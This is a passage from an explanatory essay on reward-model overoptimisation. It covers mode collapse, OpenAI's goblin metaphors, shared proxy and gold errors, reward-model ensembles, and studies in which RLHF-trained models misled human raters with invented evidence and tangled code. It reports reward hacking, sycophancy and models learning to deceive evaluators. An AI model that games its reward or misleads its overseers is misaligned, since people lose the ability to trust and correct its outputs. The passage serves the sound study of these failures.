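Requests for random numbers are a clear example. Janus (2022), in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, asked two OpenAI models for a random whole number between 0 and 100. The original GPT-3 model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. A later model, text-davinci-002, strongly preferred one number, usually 97, 33 or 42, and gave it a probability of roughly 10 to 70 per cent, depending on the wording of the prompt. A labeller who saw a single answer of "97" would have no reason to mark it down, and a gold model would be correct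 to give it full marks, because the problem appears only across many answers.

Janus first attributed text-davinci-002's tendency to pick certain numbers more often than others to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then added a prominent correction that the model had not been trained that way. The tendency is therefore not evidence about optimisation against a reward model.

The same post contains the first written account of a policy that OpenAI did optimise against a reward model. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, told Janus that his team had accidentally overoptimised a GPT policy for positive sentiment. Whatever story the policy started from, it eventually described a wedding party. Most of the transitions made sense, but in at least one case the policy ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

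*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, quotes Christiano's explanation that the reward model was a weak predictor of sentiment and was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events. A wedding was therefore the highest-scoring way to continue almost any story. The reward model may have exaggerated the difference between a wedding and, say, a reunion, but it correctly scored wedding parties as positive. Most of these stories could have received an accurate, high score for sentiment.

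Neither account explains how the team first noticed the weddings. Apart from the one with the abrupt section break, each story on its own would have looked like any other with a happy ending, so the team must have seen continuations of several different stories to recognise the pattern. It is hard to establish much more from a second-hand recollection with no published outputs or curves. The team tested only prompts from a fiction dataset, and as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI did not investigate further. Nobody reported whether the policy would also have written about weddings in response to other kinds of prompt, such as a recipe or a legal question.

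Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a "little goblin" in one answer could be harmless or even charming. OpenAI says that, unlike ordinary model bugs, the problem did not show up as a sudden fall on an evaluation or a spike in a training metric.

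After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to investigate its verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked for both to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. A word that was rare to begin with can still be rare after a 175 per cent rise, and OpenAI did not find the frequency especially alarming at the time.

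Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and both users and employees noticed. This time OpenAI broke the figures down by the ChatGPT personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses had, on average, about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses. An average over all of ChatGPT's responses would have almost completely hidden this concentration.

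The investigators then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to compare reinforcement-learning outputs for the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Creature words also became more frequent in samples without the Nerdy instructions, at nearly the same relative rate as in samples with them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy setting. Training later models on text from earlier ones could then have reinforced it.

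The Nerdy reward was a biased proxy, but removing its errors would not by itself have made an average score sensitive to repetition. An accurate judge of playful writing might reasonably give a small bonus to a good goblin metaphor. If the judge gave the same bonus the hundredth time, training would still favour goblin metaphors. The people who complained had seen many answers, whereas the reward scored each one separately. The "pls halp" template was also repeated across many summaries, although most of them were bad enough to fail individually.

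### Whether better summary statistics would be enough

Better statistics would largely solve this problem for rare failures, since an experimenter with a gold score for every response does not have to reduce them all to a mean. The table compares the earlier example of a 3 per cent collapse with a uniform decline of the same average size, assuming that scores within each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

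| Statistic | Earlier checkpoint | 3 per cent collapse | Every output slightly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Median | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 1st percentile | −1.53 | −2.48 | −1.61 |
| Expected scores below −2, per 1,000 outputs | 2.6 | 17.5 | 3.3 |

The means are identical, but the first percentile easily separates the two declines, as does the number of scores below −2. With 1,000 outputs, the expected number rises from about 3 to about 17 in the collapse, an increase that sampling error is unlikely to explain. The mean of the same 1,000 scores did not provide firm evidence of a decline. Reporting a low percentile takes almost no extra work because the scores already exist, and nobody has to decide in advance what kind of failure to look for.

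A low percentile reveals failures only if the gold model gives them low scores. Even then, it doesn't show what went wrong, because a loop, an insult and an empty response can all score −2. The next step is to read the lowest-scoring outputs. Quantiles also can't distinguish between policies whose gold scores have the same distribution but whose text differs, so they can't detect when outputs are too alike. A thousand stories that all end in wedding parties can have the same quantiles as a thousand stories with different endings.

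Gao and colleagues plot gold scores against proxy scores, but as curves of averages. A scatter plot with one point for each response would retain more information. Outputs that the proxy scores too highly would appear in one corner, with high proxy scores and low gold scores. The tornado answer to the riddle, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34, would be there. This would help to separate failures that the proxy rewards from those with other causes, such as a fault in how the system generates text.

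A scatter plot would also show a difference between policies trained with and without a KL penalty. At the same KL distance, the penalised policy's points would be shifted towards higher proxy scores, with no corresponding change in the gold average. An experimenter could then read pairs of answers from the two policies that had similar gold scores and the largest gaps in proxy score. The plot would not show why the proxy scored one answer higher, and it would not distinguish two policies that wrote differently but got the same pair of scores. It would show that a policy's answers were alike only in extreme cases, such as when the policy gave exactly the same response many times and all the points landed in one place.

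Comparing two policies prompt by prompt reveals gains and losses that cancel in the overall average. For each prompt, an experimenter subtracts one policy's average gold score from the other's, then looks at the spread of the differences. If one policy scores 0.3 higher on half the prompts and 0.3 lower on the rest, the differences form two groups, at +0.3 and −0.3, that average to zero. Failures confined to particular prompts also become easier to see, because they are no longer averaged with the prompts where nothing went wrong.

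Measuring the loss on each prompt takes many more samples than measuring an overall mean. If the scores for a single prompt have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two averages of 16 responses has a standard error of 0.35, which is larger than the effect in the example. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 200 responses from each policy. Grouping similar prompts would take fewer samples, but it helps only if the groups match the problem. OpenAI found the concentration of goblins by grouping responses by personality, and might have missed it by grouping them by length or subject. Per-prompt losses also can't distinguish different answers that deserve the same score, or show that answers to different prompts have become alike.

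Detecting sameness requires a measure that compares outputs with each other. A simple one is

S = average of s(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs of different outputs

where s is a similarity score between 0, for texts with nothing in common, and 1, for identical texts. An experimenter can calculate S for several responses to one prompt or for responses to different prompts. The comparison across prompts is the one that would be most likely to catch the wedding parties, because stories that started out unrelated would all have acquired similar endings.

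The effect of training on diversity has become a research subject of its own. Later papers that cite *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) include *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) and *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026). RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses a checker instead of a reward model.

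Whether such a measure detects a problem depends on s. Suppose that 1 per cent of a model's answers mention a goblin. If the mentions are independent, both answers will mention one in only one pair in 10,000, and even those two answers may differ in every other respect. The measure would hardly change if the number of answers mentioning goblins doubled or tripled. A measure based on shared words might also barely detect that a thousand stories all reach a wedding, if they do so in completely different language. A measure based on meaning would be better at detecting the weddings, but probably not the goblins.

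Entropy, another common measure, does not require a similarity score. It measures how unpredictable a model's output is, using the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. A policy that chooses evenly between 1,000 responses has an entropy of 6.9 nats, whether those responses are 1,000 different plots or 1,000 wordings of the same plot. leogao also reported that entropy typically falls roughly linearly during training, so a decline alone does not show that a policy has reached a harmful stage.

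The choice of measure can also affect conclusions about training methods. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), a response to Janus's post, defines mode collapse as a large rise in the model's confidence and a fall in the entropy of its outputs. By that definition, the problem was worse in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF, and some RLHF models had higher entropy than their base models. This is good evidence against treating every RLHF model as repetitive, but a model with high entropy could still keep returning to the same plot or the same advice.

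Lower diversity is not always a fault. The riddle about holes and water has one good answer, and a policy that gave it every time would have an entropy near zero. To measure diversity usefully, the experimenter has to judge how much variety each prompt calls for. The starting policy's diversity could serve as a baseline, but its answers may have been varied only because they were often wrong.

A much simpler way to find verbal tics is to count every word in large samples from two versions of a model and list the words whose frequency changed most. The experimenter would not need to suspect a particular word beforehand, so OpenAI did not have to depend on a researcher happening to notice the right one. A rise of 175 per cent would put "goblin" somewhere on the list, along with "gremlin", and the same method would probably have found "postponees" in the overoptimised summaries and "bride" in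 the wedding stories. It would also pick up many harmless changes, such as names in the news, so someone would still have to check the listed words in context.

Counting words works less well when the recurring feature is not a word, as with the invented blame in the overoptimised summaries. Counting "stubbornly" would find some cases but miss the same accusation in other words. An automated classifier could count them more reliably, but only if someone had first recognised invented blame as a category and could explain it to the classifier. The same is true of an assistant that always ends its advice by recommending a compromise, or a storyteller whose characters always reconcile.

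Once someone has identified a pattern, counting how often it occurs has clear advantages over further reading. The safety researcher had seen only a few mentions of goblins and could not have estimated from them that two-thirds came from one personality. But someone still has to decide what to count, which can take more reading. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same pattern, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Its temporary fix for GPT-5.5 in Codex had to allow for legitimate uses, so the instruction, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces, banned six named creatures and all other animals except where they were clearly relevant to the user's request.

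## Errors that the gold standard shares with the proxy

A low percentile or a prompt-by-prompt comparison is only as reliable as the gold scores used to compute it. If the gold model scores a fault too highly, a larger sample or a better statistic will not correct the result. The riddle may be an example, since the gold model scored the pothole answer slightly above the sponge answer. Such errors are most harmful when the proxy shares them, because optimisation then pushes the policy towards the fault and the change raises the gold score.

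### How a shared error raises both curves

It helps to split each score into three parts:

proxy score = quality + shared error + proxy's own error

gold score = quality + shared error + gold model's own error

The shared error is the amount by which the proxy and gold models both overrate or underrate a response. Answer length is a common source. Suppose 50 words are enough to answer a set of questions well, but both models give extra credit for longer answers. The table shows an invented policy whose answers get longer during optimisation. All averages start at zero, and the errors that only the gold model makes cancel out.

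| Average length | Quality | Shared error | Proxy's own error | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 words | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 200 words | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 400 words | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

As answers grow from 50 to 200 words, the gold score rises by 0.8 standard deviations while quality stays the same. The gold score then falls as usual, so an experimenter would keep the checkpoint with 200-word answers, which are four times as long as necessary and no better than the starting policy's. The experimenter would also conclude that the 400-word answers are better than the starting policy's, when they are half a standard deviation worse.

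Scoring another 10,000 answers would only pin down the 0.8 more precisely. Comparing the two curves doesn't help either, because subtracting one score from the other removes the shared error:

proxy score − gold score = proxy's own error − gold model's own error

Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between the curves as a sign of how far the policy exploits the proxy. At 200 words the gap is 0.4, but the whole proxy score of 1.2 is undeserved.

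The same thing happens in the simple noise case from the 2022 paper. Let quality, the shared error and the proxy's own error be independent and normally distributed with mean zero. A response with proxy score x then has

expected gold score = x · [Var(quality) + Var(shared)] / Var(proxy)

expected quality = x · Var(quality) / Var(proxy)

where Var(proxy) is the sum of the three variances. If all three are equal, a proxy score of 3 comes with an expected gold score of 2 and an expected quality of 1. The gold curve then overstates the true gain by a factor of two at every level of optimisation, and it never turns down to give a warning.

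### What the 2022 setup leaves out

In the 2022 experiments, the gold model labelled the proxies' training data, so the proxies learned its mistakes too. If the gold model favoured padded answers, a proxy that learned its labels correctly would also favour them. In the table, a larger proxy trained on the same labels would reduce its own error but not the shared error. The smooth fall in β with proxy size is good evidence that larger proxies keep agreeing with the gold model for longer, but not that they keep agreeing with people.

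The paper names this as the main limitation. One of its examples of a mismatch between labels and intent is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. It also warns that the synthetic results might not transfer to real settings because reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. If so, two reward models could both score highly a bad answer that a person would reject, and the quality that people see would start to fall earlier than the gold curve suggests.

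In the discussion on LessWrong, leogao distinguished three gaps between a reward model and what people want, and answer length can enter through any of them:

- The train–test gap: the reward model is less reliable on responses unlike those in its training data. It might never have seen a 1,000-word answer to a simple question.
- The data–reward-model gap: the reward model does not capture the preference data perfectly. It might give length more weight than the labellers did.
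- The intent–data gap: the data do not reflect what people want. Labellers might have chosen longer answers because they looked thorough.

A gold-model experiment measures the first two gaps. It cannot measure the third, because the gold model's labels take the place of human intent.

Gao and colleagues also describe how a reward model can go wrong by favouring length, even when longer answers are better on average. If informative answers tend to be long, the model can learn to reward length instead of information, and selecting on its score then produces longer answers that are no more informative. Whether the gold score reflects this failure depends on whether the gold model learned the same shortcut. It may well have done, since it came from the InstructGPT setting, where the team had seen overlong answers in other experiments. The curves can't show whether it did, because they plot scores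 and not word counts.

One reader on LessWrong suggested regularisation, which here means keeping the reward model simple so that it does not fit accidents in its data. leogao agreed that this would probably help a lot, but pointed out that it fails when the simplest rule that fits the data is a bad one. For example, "longer is better" is a very simple rule, and two reward models trained by separate teams on different comparisons could both learn it.

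### Ensembles and the errors they remove

Combining several reward models would be an obvious remedy if they made different mistakes. Another reader asked leogao whether ten reward models of 10 million parameters would do better than one of 100 million. leogao tentatively guessed that the ten would do much worse if they differed only in the split or order of their training data.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried an ensemble of roughly this kind in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained five reward models on identical data, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance between the scores. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model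 supplied the gold scores.

In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles ended with gold scores about 30 per cent higher than the average single member's. When the team randomly flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human labellers, the advantage grew to about 75 per cent. The gold score did not fall at any n up to 12,500 when the ensemble used the lowest score among its members or the variance penalty, but it did fall with the plain mean when the labels were noisy.

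In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, to prevent it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. These are large gains for a method that takes little compute, but they do not fully answer the question on LessWrong, because the comparison was with single models of the same size, not with one larger model.

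Ensembles reduce only the errors that their members do not share. Each member's score can be written as the answer's quality plus a shared error plus an individual error. Averaging five members' scores divides the variance of independent individual errors by five but leaves the shared error unchanged. Taking the lowest score selects the member with the lowest individual error and keeps the shared error, which is the same for all members. The variance penalty does not correct the shared error either, because adding the same amount to every score does not change the variance. If all five models overrate a padded answer by exactly one point, their scores have zero variance and the answer receives no penalty.

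The experiment could not have revealed such an error, because the gold model that judged the results had also labelled the training data, as in the 2022 setup. The flipped labels were a sensible addition, but random flips push the reward models in no particular direction, so they don't reproduce the bias that all the models would share if labellers systematically favoured long answers.

### Faults that every member rewards

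Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and looked directly for shared errors. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. These were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, for example, accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.8. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

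The team then used one reward model to choose the best of n responses and scored its choices with the others. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the first gave these choices clearly higher scores than reward models from other runs did. Since the runs differed only in their random seed, part of the higher score must reflect errors that the models shared because they came from the same pretraining run. The difference persisted at larger sizes.

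Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs therefore did better. With the largest reward models, the summaries they chose beat the starting policy's 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for ensembles from a single pretraining run and 85.3 per cent for the average individual model. The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data. The team suspected that the judge's errors might correlate with those of the models it judged, so they also used PaLM 2, a Google model that had not seen the data, to compare the outputs.

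The ensembles also did better when PaLM 2 was the judge, but in reinforcement learning its ratings showed more overoptimisation than the T5 judge's, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from its starting point. The authors conclude that a judge trained on the same preferences can overestimate performance. This is among the most direct evidence for hidden shared error, although PaLM 2 has its own biases, and in the dialogue task it judged the outputs of a smaller PaLM 2 model.

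Eisenstein and colleagues then identified five faults by hand and counted them during training. In assistant dialogue, the share of answers in list format rose to roughly 50 per cent for the ensemble and for three of its members. In Reddit summaries, the ensemble's policy doubled both the length of its outputs and the amount of text it copied from the post. When they rewarded news summaries for factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. "Length bias" can therefore favour longer or shorter outputs, depending on the reward.

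The human preferences explain some of these faults better than others. Labellers slightly favoured longer summaries and more copying, and optimisation greatly exaggerated both. But lists made up about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected responses, so the labellers showed no obvious preference for them. The authors suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but badly for text far from the training data, where every member can extrapolate in the same wrong way. Every reward model in the ensemble gave a positive score to one of the printed outputs, a long reply that never addresses the user's question.

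Much of the later research has made ensembles more efficient. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a reward model built from several expert subnetworks, describes earlier designs whose members share one network and differ only in their final scoring layer or in small trainable add-ons (LoRA adapters). Other designs average the parameters of several reward models into one. Eisenstein and colleagues noted that all the efficient ensembles they knew of started from a single pretrained model. On their evidence, many shared errors come from the pretrained model, so these ensembles probably keep errors that a gold model of the same family would not reveal.

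In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that when developers repeatedly update the policy and the evaluator in turn, the two often converge on shared blind spots instead of eliminating them. This claim is part of their general hypothesis about reward hacking, and "often" is not a measured rate.

### Gold standards that do not come from preferences

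An answer key cannot acquire a bias towards long explanations. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used best-of-n sampling to choose answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and counted a response as good only if its answer was correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent at n = 512. On the harder BigBench-Hard tasks, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent. If the gold standard had instead been a second preference-trained reward model with the same bias towards elaborate answers, the measured decline might have been much smaller.

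The paper prints one of the wrong responses, which the reward model scored at the 99.8th percentile of all the responses it scored. In the problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The task is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts. The response correctly works out that David does 100 pounds, but then halves David's amount instead of Sarah's. This gives Raymond 50 pounds and a difference of 50, when the correct difference is 100. The numbered steps look careful, but anyone who follows them can find the error in under a minute.

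Yu and colleagues penalise unfamiliar responses. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then subtract its prediction error from the score. This raised peak accuracy on GSM8K to 82.6 per cent, and accuracy fell only to 81.1 per cent at n = 512. It also moved the laundry answer from first place among 1,000 responses to 996th. But they think the penalty was high because the response ignored the required answer format, a fault unrelated to the arithmetic. A fault common in ordinary responses, such as moderate padding, would look familiar and might escape the penalty.

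Answer keys also miss errors in how the model reached the answer. Wang and colleagues point out that scoring only the result gives a correct guess with invented reasoning the same score as a sound derivation. If the proxy also rewards only the result, neither score reflects the bad reasoning.

A word-overlap metric is easier to satisfy without doing the task. Paulus and colleagues (2017) trained a summariser to raise its ROUGE score and got barely readable summaries. Anyone who used a similar overlap metric as the gold standard would have counted the result as a success.

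The prompt revision that Wahi describes, which raised its score from an automated judge by borrowing vocabulary, worked in much the same way. The separate measure of precision stayed flat because it did not depend on wording. If the gold standard had been a second judge that favoured the same vocabulary, both scores would have gone up. In another incident Wahi describes, corrupted labels led the system to remove correct compliance rules. Precision calculated from those labels would not have protected against this. Wahi therefore argues that a study should state what its independent measure measures and not treat it as an oracle.

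### When the gold standard is a person

Human raters are the usual solution to all these problems, but reward models learn from human choices, and hurried raters may rely on the same cues. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether optimisation makes wrong answers harder for people to detect. They used two tasks with known answers to measure correctness and human approval separately.

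In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The team optimised it with PPO against two reward models. One was trained on human judgements of such arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers.

In the second task, a model of similar size wrote Python programs. The team had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests. This imitated their raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

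The team recruited 35 experienced readers for the first task and ten students with Python experience for the second. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. None of them knew whether an output came from the model before or after optimisation.

| Setting | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
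|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but an overoptimisation curve with human approval as the gold score would have shown steady progress in all of them. With the task-specific reward, the readers' final error rate on a choice between two answers was 58.5 per cent, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

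The programming task also gives a rough measure of how much error the proxy and the raters shared. The two-test reward predicted the raters' verdicts better than actual correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.49. Two human raters correlated with each other at 0.63.

Carelessness does not explain the result, because the programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the optimised model (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The errors themselves had become harder to spot. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the optimised model produced plausible quotations and statistics. The original also sometimes argued for one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easier to notice. Incorrect programs from the optimised model had fewer helper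 functions and more tangled logic, and could pass every test that a rater wrote. When the team used actual correctness as the reward instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since raised serious problems with the question-answering half of this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference. They found that the original code cut each passage to 482 tokens during training, although the average passage has about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened examples did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passage. The policy therefore could not learn which answer was right, and the reward model could not reward it for being right, so training could only make its arguments more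 persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original pattern with the Chatbot Arena reward, in which the proxy score rose while accuracy fell. They then switched to Llama 3.1, gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, and let the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they shortened the policy's passages and hid them from the reward model again, but kept the other changes, the policy learned little beyond guessing, though its accuracy no longer fell as the proxy score rose. The full passage therefore produced most of the gain, while the newer model or the reasoning step must have stopped the decline.

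The original team replied that they limited the reward model's information deliberately, because human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole text either. The critics answer that those judges had other help, and that the paper never mentions the restriction. On the paper's main claim, the critics have the stronger argument, since developers who follow standard practice would not knowingly hide the source text from both models. But the critics did not repeat the human study or retrain with the task-specific reward. In the programming experiment, they found that the code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense programs, but they did not test whether fixing it changes the result. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened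 in production systems trained on user feedback.

The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training produces misleading answers, but the human ratings still show what people accepted. At a typical reading speed of 250 words a minute, a rater could read only about a fifth of a 5,000-token passage in three minutes. The reward model had no passage, so both had to judge largely by how convincing the argument sounded.

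### Which shared errors a reader would catch

Readers can see many of the faults that reward models share. Anyone can tell when a reply does not address the question, and anyone who checks the laundry answer will find that it is wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues examined outputs and found five faults that five reward models had failed to penalise.

Length is a harder case, because a reader may share the preference for longer summaries when the difference is small but notice the excess when it is large. The labellers, who were readers too, slightly preferred longer summaries. Someone who compares summaries that differ by ten words may choose the longer one every time, with good reason each time, and so approve every step towards a summary twice as long as it should be. The excess is easier to see when that summary is compared directly with the starting policy's. The same applies to lists, since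 a list is often a good way to answer a question and only the rise in their use from 8 to 50 per cent looks strange.

Readers are most likely to share an error with the reward model when both lack the same information. A news summary that omits the article's figures reads smoothly, and a reader who hasn't seen the article won't notice the omission. An invented quotation looks like a real one until someone searches the passage for it. Wen and colleagues warn that developers, including themselves, can also be misled when they spot-check a few outputs. If readers work under the same conditions as the labellers did, reading more outputs will only make them more confident in the same mistake.

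Clear writing can even count against the better output. In one of the programming examples, both models' programs were wrong. The original model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the benchmark's tests, and its tidy structure made the error easy to find. The optimised model's program passed only 26.8 per cent, but its nested loops were so hard to follow that the rater relied on tests instead. The program passed all the tests the rater used, and the rater accepted it.

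## How bad outputs change with training stage and model size

Wen and colleagues' two wrong programs, one written before optimisation and one after, had different kinds of fault. The kinds of fault may also differ between any two points on a score curve. So a developer who has read the outputs of a small policy, or of one late checkpoint, may know little about the faults of a larger policy or an earlier checkpoint, even one with the same score.

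### Two policy sizes with the same gap

Gao and colleagues optimised two GPT-3 policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. They also tried a 3-billion-parameter proxy and saw similar results. They thought the larger policy's gold score might peak at a much shorter KL distance, because a more capable policy might find the proxy's weaknesses sooner.

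The larger policy's gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both. The larger policy's gold score started higher and rose less before peaking. Its KL distance was also lower after the same number of reinforcement-learning steps.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" concludes that the larger policy did not put more optimisation pressure on the proxy than the smaller one. It suggests this may be because reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles Bayesian updating, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A larger policy may simply have a better prior, meaning it models the human demonstrations more accurately. The paper calls the experiment brief and warns that two policy sizes may be too few to reveal a trend.

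The two policies could have the same gap and still write different kinds of bad text, because the gap is the proxy score minus the gold score, averaged over all responses. Suppose one in ten of the small policy's answers breaks down into ungrammatical strings of words, and the proxy overrates only those answers, by 4 each. The gap is then 0.4. It is also 0.4 if the large policy writes correct English but adds a needless paragraph to every answer, and the proxy overrates each paragraph by 0.4. A reader would tell the two policies apart within a few answers. Readers can't make this comparison from the published material, because the only answers printed in the paper, to the riddle about holes and water, all come from the 1.2-billion-parameter policy.

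### Do larger policies fail more fluently?

Small policies may write ungrammatical text where large ones write fluent padding, but this is only a hypothesis. A plausible mechanism is that reinforcement learning can only reward text the policy writes, and a larger model writes fewer ungrammatical sentences to begin with. Experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) support the more general point that a reward model's effect depends on the policy. The reward model that led to the highest true reward differed from one language model to another.

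Some evidence on sycophancy also fits. Wang and colleagues describe a test in which Pandey and colleagues compared twelve models and found that larger ones were more sycophantic, apparently because they were better at working out what the user believed. An answer that agrees with a user's mistake is a bad output, but it can still be fluent. However, the test compared finished models, which differ in much more than size, and it does not show that smaller models write ungrammatically under the same pressure.

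Other published samples are evidence against a simple division of broken and fluent failures by model size. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports both kinds in responses from plain PPO training. One response strung aerospace terms together into near-nonsense. Another discussed Caribbean travel at length but left out the price comparison with Las Vegas that the user had asked for. The paper does not sort these examples by policy size or checkpoint.

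The training method also affects the kind of bad outputs a policy produces. Most of the failures printed in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) drift gradually away from what the user wanted. When the team penalised long responses, the policy could still exploit the reward in other ways, such as by being too cautious. If two policies of different sizes had also been trained under different penalties, a reader could not attribute a difference in their faults to size.

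### Three sizes without a separate reward model

A larger study of size comes from methods that skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the labelled comparisons themselves. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, it minimises

loss = −log σ( λ · [ log π(y_w)/π_init(y_w) − log π(y_l)/π_init(y_l) ] )

where σ is the logistic function and λ controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

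In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of λ. The gold score was the rate at which GPT-4 preferred a model's summaries to the reference summaries.

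Win rates rose and then fell as KL distance increased. Under the same constraints, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point than the 6.9-billion-parameter model, performed worse and overoptimised almost immediately. The larger model was less prone to overoptimisation and showed little or none with IPO. Each win rate was estimated from 256 prompts, so one near 50 per cent has a standard error of about three percentage points. That is precise enough to show the broad pattern but not small differences between checkpoints.

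In the 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues enlarged the policy and kept the proxy fixed. In DPO, the policy is also the reward model, with an implicit reward of λ · log(π/π_init), so enlarging the policy enlarges the reward model too. The 2022 experiments also showed that larger proxies reduce overoptimisation, which could explain part of the apparent contradiction between the two results. However, Rafailov and colleagues found that the accuracy of the implicit reward barely predicted win rates under DPO or SLiC.

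They also measured one feature of the text, its length, and calculated how much of the variation in each model's implicit reward it explained. Length explained much more for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger two. They suggest that models with limited capacity rely more on simple features. If so, the padding hypothesis could be backwards, and small policies may pad more than large ones. But a correlation with length does not show whether the extra words were repetition, irrelevant detail or useful information, and the paper prints no summaries. Correcting for length did not stop overoptimisation, so the models probably had other faults too.

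A small example in the paper shows that two policies can have the same training loss and write entirely different text. In the example, a prompt has three possible responses. One labeller prefers the first to the second, and another prefers the second to the first. The loss is lowest whenever those two responses are equally probable. A policy can therefore minimise the loss by giving each of them half its probability, or by giving almost all its probability to the third response, which no labeller ever saw, and splitting the rest equally between the first two.

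### When behaviour changes abruptly

A fault may also appear only above a certain model size, so tests on smaller models would miss it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) looked for such thresholds outside language. They trained agents in four simulated environments with nine faulty rewards, and varied the size of the agents' networks by two to four orders of magnitude. In five of the nine cases, larger agents earned a lower true reward. In four of those five, the behaviour changed abruptly at some size.

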